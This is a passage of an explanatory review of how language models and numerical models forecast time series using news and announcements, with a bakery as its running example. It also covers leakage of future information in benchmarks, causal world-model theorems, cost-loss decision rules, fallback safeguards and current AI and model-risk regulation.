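GPT-4o had the best average rank in this benchmark, 4.38, though its lead over Llama-3.1-405B, at 4.52, was within the margin of error. But GPT-4o's average score was much worse, at 0.274 against 0.159, where lower is better. Rank depends only on which model did better on each task, so a terrible forecast counts against a model no more than a slightly inferior one. GPT-4o usually did well but occasionally missed by more than five times the range of the true values, for example in a task whose text used scientific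 notation.

Williams and colleagues capped the score of such failures at 5. Even with the cap, one failure in every 43 forecasts would explain the whole gap between the two models. This would matter to a shop because one order for 5,000 loaves could cost more than small improvements save in a year.

The language models forecast well when the text made plain statements about the future. On these tasks, Llama scored 0.075 and GPT-4o 0.121 (lower is better), while the best of seven purely numerical methods scored 0.292. The language models were less reliable when the text described causes and left them to work out the consequences. GPT-4o scored 0.858 on those tasks, worse than all seven numerical methods, which could not read the text.

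### Finding the event

In practice, the bakery's software has to find the relevant information itself. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) turned 279 forecasting tasks into search problems by spreading the relevant facts over several documents and mixing these with misleading ones, for a total of 10,342 documents. For the bakery, a misleading document might describe a festival beside another bakery, last year's festival, or the effect of this year's festival on parking.

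Tang and colleagues tested five research agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, read and summarise. OpenAI's Codex recovered 27.9% of the relevant facts, while the other four recovered between 3.3% and 4.3%. Codex found about half of the relevant documents, so it often had the right page but failed to extract the relevant fact. Summaries also tended to omit figures and qualifying words. For example, a summary might change "may draw 5,000 visitors" to "will draw large crowds", leaving the forecaster without the estimated attendance or any sign that it was uncertain.

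The researchers then passed each agent's findings to a small Gemini model, which made the forecast:

| Text given to the forecaster | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.341 |
| The original relevant text | 0.253 |
| Codex's findings | 0.336 |
| Findings of the other four agents | 0.566 to 0.649 |

With four of the five agents, searching made the forecast much worse than using the sales history alone. Findings from the fifth, Codex, made almost no difference to this forecaster but helped a second one, MoiraiAgent, whose error fell from 0.357 to 0.322. In a further test on some of the tasks, removing the misleading material from Codex's findings closed about half the gap between the results with those findings and the results with the correct facts.

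Agents were most often misled by documents whose account of the past did not match the data. For example, a report might claim that the bakery's sales have doubled every June. The software has the June sales and could check the claim, but the agents often accepted such reports.

Future events were the hardest to find. In the 80 tasks that experts wrote, Codex recovered 26% of the facts about the past but only 16% of those about the future, such as planned maintenance or an announced change of policy. Tang and colleagues point out that the observed history offers no starting point for finding future events. If the bakery's sales dipped on 4 March, an agent can search for what happened that day, but nothing in the sales record would prompt it to search for festivals in June.

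Checking a fixed list of sources avoids part of this difficulty. SeMob, for example, took its events from the calendars of large venues. A bakery could check the council's events page every week, even when its sales figures look normal.

A language model wrote the documents in *Dr-CiK*, and the collection lacks the conflicting sources and documents of doubtful origin found on the web. Tang and colleagues therefore expect agents to do worse outside the benchmark. The experts who wrote the 80 tasks could also see each complete series, including the future period they described as not yet observed. Hindsight makes it easier to choose the announcements that mattered, whereas a deployed system would have to read many that changed nothing.

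When there is no announcement to find, a model has to guess which events will occur in the forecast period. In one setting of *TFRBench*, the model does this after looking up past events. On electricity data, this procedure cut the error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2.85 to 1.33, perhaps because holidays and seasons are easy to predict. An error below 1 would beat repeating the last seasonal cycle, so the forecast was still worse than that simple method. On the workload of a data centre, the same procedure raised the error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1.12 to 5.46, because the load depended on the centre's internal processes and guesses about outside events only added errors.

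*TFRBench* also gave models explanations written with knowledge of the actual future events. With these, the share of forecasts that beat the simple repeat rose from about 40% to 57%. The 57% is close to an upper limit, because the program that wrote the explanations had up to three attempts at each and got feedback based on the real outcome.

### Dating the event

An announced event has at least two dates that matter: when people could first know about it and when it takes place. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) records both in a benchmark of 14 datasets from eight fields. In one example, a sales campaign became known on 2 March and ran from 16 to 26 March. A forecast may use the campaign only if it is made on or after 2 March.

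If a test breaks this rule, later information leaks into the forecast and makes the model look better at predicting events than it is. Leakage is hard to prevent when a program searches the web for old news. A search limited to June may return text written in September, because the page carries the wrong date or somebody updated it later.

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a search returned information from after the forecast's cutoff date. The question was which leader would be the first to leave office by the end of 2025, and the forecast was supposed to use only information available in mid-June. The search returned an article with material from 7 September. Gemini 3.1 Pro put the probability at 92% with that article and 0% without it.

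To reduce leakage, Tan and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, separately check every item the search returned. An item stayed only if both judged it authentic and agreed on its publication date. The researchers then hired 47 specialists, including meteorologists and power engineers, to check a sample of 500 items. The number containing information from the future fell from 43 (8.6%) before the filter to 8 (1.6%) after it.

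Five of the eight leaks were one day early. Tan and colleagues consider this negligible for forecasts of three and seven days, but one day is a third of a three-day forecast. One of these items, meant for an electricity forecast, contained a midnight temperature that the weather service did not publish until the next day. The largest leak was 24 days, in an item that treated export licences for computer chips as already granted. The filter also left many smaller dating errors. After filtering, 405 of the 500 items had the correct date, up from 305.

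A model's training text can also contain the outcomes it is asked to predict. If that text runs to the end of 2025, it may include a share price from 2024, and filtering the search results will not remove it. Tan and colleagues tested models on share prices from before the end of their training, and the models did 147% better than on prices from after it. *LEAF* is therefore a living benchmark, to which its researchers keep adding new test periods as models are trained on more recent text.

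Wrong dates also make forecasts worse outside of tests. Chen and colleagues took four forecasting models that use text and corrupted the text by randomly either replacing each item with something irrelevant or moving it to the wrong time. One model, GPT4MTS, had an error of 1.08 without text, 0.97 with the correct text and 1.08 with the corrupted text. Three of the four models lost most or all of their gain from the text. Because the two kinds of corruption were mixed, the result does not isolate the effect of a wrong date. But if a festival were entered a week late, the bakery would probably have too little bread on one Saturday and too much on the next.

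### Judging the direction

*LEAF* gives models real news and has them predict whether a value will rise, fall or stay about the same. The models also estimate the probability of events such as an interest-rate cut. Tan and colleagues tested 16 models. Adding events improved the commercial models' trend forecasts by 30% and their event probabilities by 25%.

The gains depended heavily on the subject. These are the shares of correct trend forecasts by Claude Opus 5:

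| Forecast | History only | With events |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, 3 days | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| Electricity demand, 3 days | 50.6% | 64.7% |
| Shares of mid-sized companies, 3 months | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Shares of large companies, 1 day | 39.7% | 38.9% |

News about a large company usually affects its share price within minutes, so little of the effect is left to predict by the time a forecast is made. A cold front announced on Monday, however, has still not arrived by Monday evening, so a forecast made then can use the announcement to predict its effects.

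Some of the "events" were themselves forecasts. The items that the specialists checked include a weather advisory that predicted freezing drizzle for the afternoon and a market report that projected more than 10 GW of solar output from a coming Friday. Using such forecasts is legitimate and sensible, but it means that part of the gain on weather and electricity comes from predictions that meteorologists and engineers had already made, which the language model read and applied to the right series.

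The specialists also assessed how the search agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, interpreted each event. They accepted about 90% of its labels for whether an event was good or bad for the target, but only 17.3% (52 of 300) of its explanations of why. The most common fault was an unsupported inference, such as a claim that new chip factories around the world would move the price of one type of computer memory.

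Tan and colleagues did not pass these explanations on to the forecasting models, so the 17.3% figure doesn't measure how the 16 models reasoned. It is still a reason to be wary of approving an adjustment because its explanation sounds convincing. For example, a planner might accept "the festival will raise sales because visitors will want breakfast" without noticing that the festival starts at noon.

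An invented explanation can also make the forecast less accurate. In *TFRBench*, asking Gemini 3 Pro to explain its reasoning before forecasting reduced its error on solar power from 1.04 to 0.83 but raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.72 to 1.11. The paper calls the second effect "narrative bias", meaning that the model makes up a cause for mostly random movements and then extends that explanation into the future.

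### Estimating the size

Language models have the least advantage when a decision requires a numerical forecast, such as how many loaves a baker will need. In *LEAF*'s tests on hourly temperatures and electricity demand, most language models with access to the news only matched numerical models without it. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with an error of 0.64 on three-day hourly weather forecasts, compared with 0.69 for Chronos-2 and between 0.74 and 1.00 for the other four language models in that comparison.

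The result was different for each day's highest and lowest values. For weather three days ahead, all five language models had errors between 0.68 and 0.83 when given events, while Chronos-2 had an error of 1.03. This is probably because weather reports state the expected high and low as numbers, which a model can copy, whereas it has to work out the temperatures for the hours in between. Chronos-2 received only past temperatures in this test, but it can also accept predicted temperatures as a covariate. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the weather report helps than that a language model is needed to read it.

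A language model can also misjudge how long an effect will last. *World2TS* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,159 real events and linked them to time series in six fields. It tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an agent called CastFSR-Zero on one series from each field, with and without the events as context. Context lowered the error in 49 of 54 comparisons across three measures of error.

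The 54 comparisons come from only 18 pairs of forecasts, because each pair was compared on three measures of the same errors. The context also included a description of each series, so the events may not account for all of the improvement. But an improvement in nearly every case is good evidence that the context as a whole was useful.

In one case, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had switched from daily to weekly reporting, and the record showed several days near zero followed by a spike on Friday. When given the announcement of this change, the model forecast another Friday spike instead of smoothing it away, and the error fell by 97%. In another case, the model was given information about power cuts after a storm and forecast that they would keep reducing electricity demand. Demand had already begun to follow its usual pattern, and the error rose by 93%.

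Even with context, the three systems forecast the transport and energy series less accurately than PatchTST, a neural network trained on each series' past values. On the energy series, context reduced GPT-5.6's average error from 0.31 to 0.26, but PatchTST's error was 0.17 without any context. Daily and weekly cycles explain most of the variation in electricity demand, so news can add little to the forecasts of a model that has learned those cycles precisely.

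All the events that Liu and colleagues supplied took place before the forecast origin, and the instructions told the models to treat these events mainly as explanations for changes already in the data. The test therefore measures whether a model can understand a past shock and judge how long it will last. That ability would help the café owner judge whether the drop in sales is permanent once the office staff have left, but it would not have helped her the day before they moved.

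The selection of events also made the test easier. Liu and colleagues' software kept a holiday as a candidate only if the series had moved around that date. A working system cannot filter future holidays this way, so it has to predict which ones will affect the series.

### Letting a numerical model do the arithmetic

Some language models are bad at producing long lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B, two fairly small open models, to forecast directly from the history and the text. The models' errors were 8.5 and 10 times those of a forecast that just repeated the last season. Chronos-2 had the lowest error in the benchmark, at 0.73 times that baseline. The larger commercial models in *LEAF* did far better than the two small models, so not all language models fail this way.

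Another approach is to have a language model correct a numerical model's forecast. When Qwen3.6-27B revised the forecasts of Chronos-2, the error fell by 6% on a set of share prices but rose by 10% on transport data and 12% on retail data. These revisions resemble the small overrides of human planners, which often made a good forecast worse. A model told to revise a forecast may change it even when the text contains no real news.

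Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, reverse the order. A language model first reads the text and makes a rough forecast. Chronos-2 then receives this forecast as a covariate, next to the sales history, and produces the final numbers. It also receives a measure of how far to trust the rough forecast. The language model makes its forecast several times, and for each future day the software calculates

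uncertainty = variance of the repeated forecasts / variance of the history

The bakery's sales have a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so the variance of the history is 100. If three readings of the festival page give forecasts of 240, 300 and 360 loaves, their variance is 2,400 and the uncertainty is 2,400/100 = 24. If the organiser has written that she will buy 200 loaves, the three forecasts might be 295, 300 and 305, and the uncertainty would be 0.17. Ram and colleagues train Chronos-2 to rely more on the rough forecast in the second case.

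Their system reduced the average error by up to 12% compared with leading numerical models and language models used alone. But the measure of trust captures only how much the repeated forecasts differ, so it can miss a mistake they all share. For example, if the page is about the 2020 festival, every reading of it may give about 300 loaves.

The training text is another reason for caution. Real series with matching news are scarce, so Ram and colleagues had a language model write commentary for existing series. This model could see the future values and based its hints about what would come next on them. The researchers argue that real commentary contains similar hints, and the gains on real text support this. But a council's closure notice gives a road and a date, without the kind of forecast that an analyst's note about oil prices usually contains.

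Together, the experiments favour a division of labour. Agents are poor at discovering announcements, so a person or a regular feed should supply them where possible. Language models are fairly good at reading a clear notice and judging the direction of its effect. A numerical model with past examples is usually the safer choice for estimating the size of the effect, and the language model's estimate is most useful when there are no past examples.

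### Has anyone tested a first occurrence?

That last case also has the least evidence. None of these benchmarks separately scores events of a kind the series has never contained.

*Context is Key* comes close to testing whether models can estimate the effect of an unfamiliar event, since a cash machine's closure may well be new to its series. But the model is given the effect on withdrawals in the text, so it does not have to estimate it. *LEAF* uses events from after the models' training, but most of them are new examples of familiar kinds, such as storms, company results and interest-rate decisions. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues lets models use future events that were already public, but its scores for context do not separate these events from news, holidays and product descriptions.

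When a food festival is new to the bakery, a language model's training data may still include accounts of festivals in many other towns. This is the main reason to expect the model to help. For an event that is new to everyone, the model would have to extrapolate from distant parallels. In January 2020, its training data could have included accounts of the 1918 influenza and of shoppers emptying shelves before hurricanes, but not of a modern lockdown.

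Giving a current model the sales data and news up to February 2020 and asking it to forecast March would not show whether it can anticipate events, because its training text is full of articles about the toilet paper shortage. *Dr-CiK* replaces names and shifts dates to make such recall harder, but a model would probably recognise a worldwide pandemic under any name. This kind of leakage is most likely for the first occurrences that people remember best.

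A fair test would require events that have not happened yet. Researchers would save each announcement when it appears, record the model's forecast before the outcome, and include announcements that turn out to have no effect. They would also need a great many announcements. If 2% of announcements concern something new to the series, a collection of 500 would contain ten. A model that judged the direction correctly in seven of those ten cases could have a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

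## What should a system know and be able to do before it is deployed?

Before a company releases a system, it can work out which sudden changes the system could forecast and which it will have to cope with unforecast. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a structural break, such as the café's loss of its office customers:

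1. Something that happens beforehand makes the break predictable.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has this information at the forecast origin.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to choose the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and so is their stated uncertainty.

All six conditions must hold. Castle and colleagues illustrate them with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which followed an undersea earthquake near Sumatra. Nobody at the time had the information needed to predict the earthquake. Once the wave had started, physical theory could be used to predict its speed and path, but the Indian Ocean lacked the warning devices that already existed in the Pacific. It has them now, and with accurate measurements forecasters can predict when and where a tsunami will strike to within fairly small intervals.

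The same conditions apply to the closed bridge, the panic buying of 2020 and the gang with a new fraud scheme:

| Condition | Bridge closure | Panic buying | Fraud scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cause | The council's decision | The spread of the virus | The gang's preparations |
| Relevant information | The notice | Infections and sales abroad | The gang's plans |
| Available in time | Yes | Partly | No |
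| Used by the model | No, if it uses only speeds | No | No |
| A way to choose the model | A closed bridge carries no cars | Doubtful, without an earlier pandemic on record | No labelled examples |
| Useful accuracy | Yes | Perhaps for which products, less so for when | No |

An engineer only has to connect the closure notice to the router. A British retailer in February 2020 would also have had to judge whether the Italian sales figures applied to Britain. The bank cannot get the gang's plans, so it has to prepare for attacks without forecasting them.

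Economic breaks are also hard to forecast. Some causes of the 2007–09 financial crisis were visible beforehand, such as risky mortgage lending. Others depended on decisions that could have gone differently, such as letting the bank Lehman Brothers fail. Some huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later. Castle and colleagues say they have no clear-cut example of an economic break that anyone forecast.

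They therefore add two fallbacks, forecasting how a break will unfold once it has begun and using a robust method that stops the same error from recurring day after day. Suppose the café's sales drop from 100 sandwiches a day to 70. An average of the past 30 days takes 30 days to come down to 70, whereas a forecast that copies yesterday's sales is 30 too high only once, apart from daily noise. However, copying yesterday's sales is less accurate on ordinary days. If sales vary with a standard deviation of 10, the typical error is about 14 sandwiches, compared with 10 for the average.

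### Advance knowledge and how it goes stale

Castle and colleagues distinguish information about the regular forces in a series from information about what causes sudden shifts. A model of how much money people hold might use prices, incomes and interest rates. The Banking Act of 1984 changed those holdings abruptly by allowing interest on accounts that customers could draw on at any time. An economist who looked only at economic data would not have found the cause of this shift, because it was a change in the law.

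A deployed system may need five kinds of outside knowledge, each of which comes from a different source and goes out of date in a different way.

Timetables come from whoever runs the event, or from astronomers for eclipses. An eclipse table stays correct for decades, but organisers can move a football match to another day a few weeks beforehand, so software that copied the fixture list in August will be wrong about some matches by March. The software should fetch the list again regularly and record when it last updated successfully.

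News of planned changes, such as closures and product launches, comes from whoever decided on them. This is sometimes another department of the same company, like the developers who know when a new payment page will go live. Announcements become outdated when work starts late or someone reverses the decision, and the employee who posted the notice may never correct it. A useful entry therefore includes an expected end, a contact and a date for checking it again.

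Engineers and other specialists can supply physical and causal constraints, such as the effect of a road closure. This knowledge stays accurate longest, but it can become outdated when people alter the equipment. A rule that a region's solar output never exceeds 10 GW becomes wrong once households install enough new panels.

Knowledge of other people's incentives comes from those who deal with them, such as fraud investigators or the utility staff who receive requests from data-centre developers. This knowledge can become outdated as soon as the system uses it. For example, if the system starts checking payments above $50, thieves may switch to spending $49.

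Only the operator can measure the system's own effects, usually by experiment, as Google did with its routing penalties. The result depends on how many people follow the advice. In the example of the two roads between towns, if 5% of drivers follow an app onto the side road, their trip takes 13 minutes instead of about 21 on the main road. If half of all drivers follow it, the side road becomes much slower than the main road. An experiment in the app's first year could therefore support advice that does harm a few years later, once many more drivers follow it.

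### Does robustness require a causal model?

A causal model records which things influence which, and how strongly, so people can calculate what would happen if one of them changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned such a model, at least approximately. An "agent" here is anything that makes decisions towards a goal, including a router.

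Suppose records show that a bridge closes on 60% of days when the river is high. The water may cover the approach road, or storms may both raise the river and bring winds that close the bridge. Both explanations fit the records. A dam operator upstream then announces that it will release water on a calm day. The routing system should avoid the bridge that day if high water causes the closures, but not if wind does. To choose correctly other than by luck, the system needs information about which explanation is true.

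The proof shows how to extract that knowledge from the router's choices. Say the bridge takes 10 minutes when open and costs the driver 40 when closed, while a tunnel always takes 19. We tell the router that the operator will release the water with probability q, and that otherwise the bridge will be open. If high water closes the bridge with probability p, the average time by bridge is

10 + 30 × q × p

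The tunnel becomes the best choice when this exceeds 19, which happens when q × p exceeds 0.3. If the router switches to the tunnel at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.6. If it never switches, it treats the river as harmless. Richens and Everitt repeat this test for each variable that affects the outcome, working back from effects to causes, until they have the whole causal model.

The theorem has four main premises:

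- The agent receives a correct description of each change.
- It decides well after every change in a very large set, which covers every variable in its environment and random mixtures of changes.
- Its decisions don't influence the environment.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.

The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after a known change.

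Later work relaxed some of the premises. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, as a popular router's do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can achieve many goals consisting of several steps. They proved that such an agent's choices reveal the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

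√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit for an event with a probability of 1% is 1.5 percentage points. This is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, and they also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate results needs no world model. Their theorem further assumes that transition probabilities stay the same over time, which excludes the changes that cause reactive systems the most trouble.

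*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Nayebi emphasises that theorems of this type can show only that an agent must learn the distinctions its tasks require. A router whose tests never include a closure can therefore score perfectly without any knowledge of closures.

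*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a detailed commentary on LessWrong, objects to the 2024 theorem's first premise, that the agent receives a description of the change. It calls this unnatural because real agents have to discover changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without a description is strictly harder, so any agent that can do it could also adapt with one, and the theorem still applies. The reply is correct, but it leaves open how the system will find out about a change, which was the whole difficulty with the bridge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the description and concludes that the agent's memory of its own experience must then contain the information.

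The commentary also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not contain a separate component that works like one. This matters for deployment mainly because inspecting the software for a causal model would be a poor substitute for testing the system's decisions.

The theorem does not cover how a system will perform outside the assumed set of changes. Richens and Everitt note that some changes, such as the appearance of new variables, do not fit their framework naturally. A causal model of grocery shopping from 2019 could have been accurate about prices, weather and holidays but lacked a variable for a lockdown. The theorem also does not imply that adding a causal diagram to a system will make it robust.

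Experiments give mixed results on that last point. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training often beats methods that keep only the inputs whose relation to the outcome should stay the same when conditions change. One reason is that these methods discard useful inputs. For example, a model that predicts skin cancer only from its causes may remain valid in a population with different skin tones, but it ignores symptoms.

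Kostin and colleagues prove that causal knowledge helps most when the change is large and some labelled examples from the new setting are available to show which of several candidate models to trust. If two candidates differ only slightly in accuracy, no method can reliably pick the better one from a small sample, and halving the difference roughly doubles the number of examples needed. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found in simulated environments that a correct causal diagram helped when some of the environment was hidden or its layout had changed, but had no direct benefit when the model could observe everything.

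A company therefore has good reason to build the causal rules it is sure of into the system, such as the effect of closing a road. The company still has to test the system on changes those rules do not cover.

### When should a system act before the data confirm a danger?

Suppose an underpass may flood tonight. Closing it costs the city 10, in any unit, and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the flood comes. If the probability of a flood is p, leaving the underpass open costs p × 1,000 on average. The city should close it when

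p × 1,000 > 10

or when p exceeds 1%. In general, protection that costs C and prevents a loss L is worthwhile when the probability exceeds C/L.

This threshold is far below the certainty people usually mean by confirmation. If the city waited until it was 95% sure, it would leave the underpass open at a 50% chance of flooding and accept an average loss of 500 to save 10. The rule also sets a higher threshold for acting when the possible loss is smaller. If wrongly refusing a card payment costs a bank $10 in lost goodwill, the bank should block the $180 headphones purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds 5.6%, but a $20 purchase only when it exceeds 50%.

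Most alarms will be false when the threshold is this low. Suppose the underpass floods on one night in 1,000, and a water sensor detects 90% of floods but also raises an alarm on 2% of dry nights. Over 1,000 nights there will be about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so the chance of a flood after an alarm is 4.3%. Closing is right, although about 22 of every 23 alarms are false. With false alarms on 10% of dry nights, the chance falls to 0.9%, just below the threshold. These are the average costs over 1,000 nights:

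| Policy | Closures | Flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Close every night | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Close on an alarm, 2% false | 209 | 100 | 309 |
| Close on an alarm, 10% false | 1,008 | 100 | 1,108 |

Protection may also be only partly effective. If half the drivers go around the barrier, closing the underpass prevents a loss of 500 instead of 1,000, and the threshold doubles to 2%. This can happen when drivers learn to ignore the barrier after repeated false alarms. C also has to include harm to everyone, not just the operator's expenses. For example, when an app marks a road as closed, the villages on the diversion bear some of that harm.

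The rule depends on an accurate probability. If floods followed 2% of the nights when a model gave a probability of 0.5%, the city should treat the model's 0.5% as 2% and close the underpass. But the city needs a long record to find such an error. If the true rate is 2%, there is still a 9% chance of at most one flood in 200 such nights, and one is the number the city would expect if the 0.5% forecast were accurate.

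If an event has never happened before, the city may have only conflicting opinions about how likely it is. Suppose one engineer puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 3%, and the city trusts them equally. The average is 1.55%, so the city should close the underpass. If all the plausible estimates were between 2% and 20%, it could act without settling the disagreement.

Sometimes checking first is better than either closing the underpass immediately or leaving it open. If sending someone to look at the water costs 1 and closing the underpass costs 10, then at a 1.55% risk, checking first costs an average of 1 + 0.0155 × 10, or about 1.2. This works only if the inspector can get there and close the underpass before it becomes dangerous.

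A flood warning can look mistaken because people acted on it and avoided harm. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the brakes repaired and soon afterwards makes an emergency stop. The driver doesn't fault the garage because the predicted accident never happened. A city that judges its warnings should record what it did after each one, as well as whether anyone was harmed.

### Safeguards for events that nobody foresaw

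The cost-loss rule requires somebody to have thought of the danger. For everything else, a system needs general safeguards that work whatever the cause.

An operating limit states the conditions in which the operator has evidence that the system works. For the backup generator with no record of running above 35 degrees, the limit might be 35 degrees. Software must be able to check the limit when it makes a decision, so "normal traffic" is too vague, but "at least ten phone readings on this road in the past month" is specific enough. The limits should also cover the age of outside information. An empty list of closures can mean that every road is open or that the feed broke days ago, and the router should treat these cases differently.

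A system can abstain when it is outside its limits, either by passing the decision to a person or by declining to make it. If it abstains based on unusual inputs, it will miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal, as the speeds on the bridge did at 17:40. Abstention also requires enough people to review the cases. A bank that handles 200,000 payments a day and abstains on 1% of them creates 2,000 cases a day. If its investigators can check 100, the other 1,900 need an automatic answer, which the bank has to choose in advance.

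A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. It should be safe without the information or connection whose loss triggered it, and remain safe when many copies of the system use it at the same time. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed how a fallback can fail the second requirement. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage affected nearly a third of the city. It also disrupted the mobile networks that cars use to contact remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). One driverless taxi that stops to ask for help is a nuisance, but Axios points out that hundreds of them could be dangerous during an earthquake, flood or fire.

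Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars did not appear to have a software fault and called the event an "operational management failure". According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

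Average demand is a poor guide to how many remote staff a fleet needs. Suppose 500 cars together pass 250 traffic signals a minute and request help at one unlit signal in ten. If one signal in 1,000 is normally unlit, the fleet sends one request every 40 minutes. If a third of the signals lose power, it sends about eight a minute. Handling those requests at two minutes each takes 17 people, while on an ordinary day one person would be idle most of the time. A company can keep extra staff on call, or reduce the need for them by letting one person authorise a rule for the whole area.

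Gradual release limits the damage from faults that appear early, but it gives weak evidence about rare ones. Ten cars that run for 30 days without an incident provide 300 car-days of evidence. By the rule of three, the risk could still be 1% per car per day, which would mean ten incidents a day in a fleet of 1,000. Ten cars would also never produce a backlog of requests, so the company has to simulate full-scale demand on its support staff before the fleet reaches that size.

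Stress tests on invented scenarios can cover events that have never occurred. A tester might replay traffic from an ordinary Tuesday but mark an open motorway as closed, cut off the speed data, or switch off every signal in a district. The tester doesn't have to foresee the cause. Mobile networks can fail because of a power cut, a fire or a cyberattack, and one test of 500 cars without a connection covers much of what these failures have in common. Such a test shows how the system responds to a scenario but doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is. Its results also depend on the simulator. If simulated drivers wait patiently behind a stopped car, the test may miss the jam that real drivers would cause.

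The published evidence for these safeguards is uneven. The San Francisco outage is a single event, so it shows that a shared fallback can fail but not how often.

### What do current rules require?

Some of these safeguards appear in official rules. ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles, and the EU AI Act covers AI in many fields. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers statistical models at American banks.

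| Rules | Before release | After release | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones and judge the remaining risk | Watch for new hazards on the road | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 15 and 72 | Assess foreseeable risks, test the system and make it robust | Collect performance data and update the risk assessment | Binding, from the end of 2027 for the first systems |
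| US bank guidance | Validate the model, normally before its first use | Monitor it and compare its output with real outcomes | Not enforceable |

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken. An example is a car that stops at an unlit signal, as its designers intended, and blocks a fire engine. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers aim to make the known and unknown hazardous groups small enough by fixing known problems and searching for unknown ones. A situation that first occurs on the road can belong to the unknown hazardous group, and no search can prove that this group is empty.

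Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system before release against metrics chosen in advance. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. It also requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased output can become new input. Article 72 requires providers to plan how they will collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use. None of these articles specifically requires a calendar or a feed of announcements, but it would be hard for a provider to argue that roadworks or public holidays are unforeseeable.

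These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

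Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on part of Article 9 and guidance on monitoring after release, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Many of the systems that fail for lack of advance information are outside the high-risk category. The Act's list includes credit scoring and safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. It leaves out stock ordering and exempts software that detects financial fraud. An ordinary navigation app is probably outside the category too, because it advises drivers and does not control the traffic system.

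Under the American guidance of 17 April 2026, which replaced a 2011 letter, banks should in most cases validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes this impossible, they should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Banks should also look at risk across all their models, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together.

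After release, banks should check whether a model still works as products, clients and markets change, and compare its output with actual outcomes. For a fraud detector, labels arrive late, which delays this comparison, so the bank also needs earlier signs of trouble. The guidance allows "overlays", or adjustments to a model's output, so staff could override the output when they know of a change that the model doesn't account for.

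The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use these technologies.
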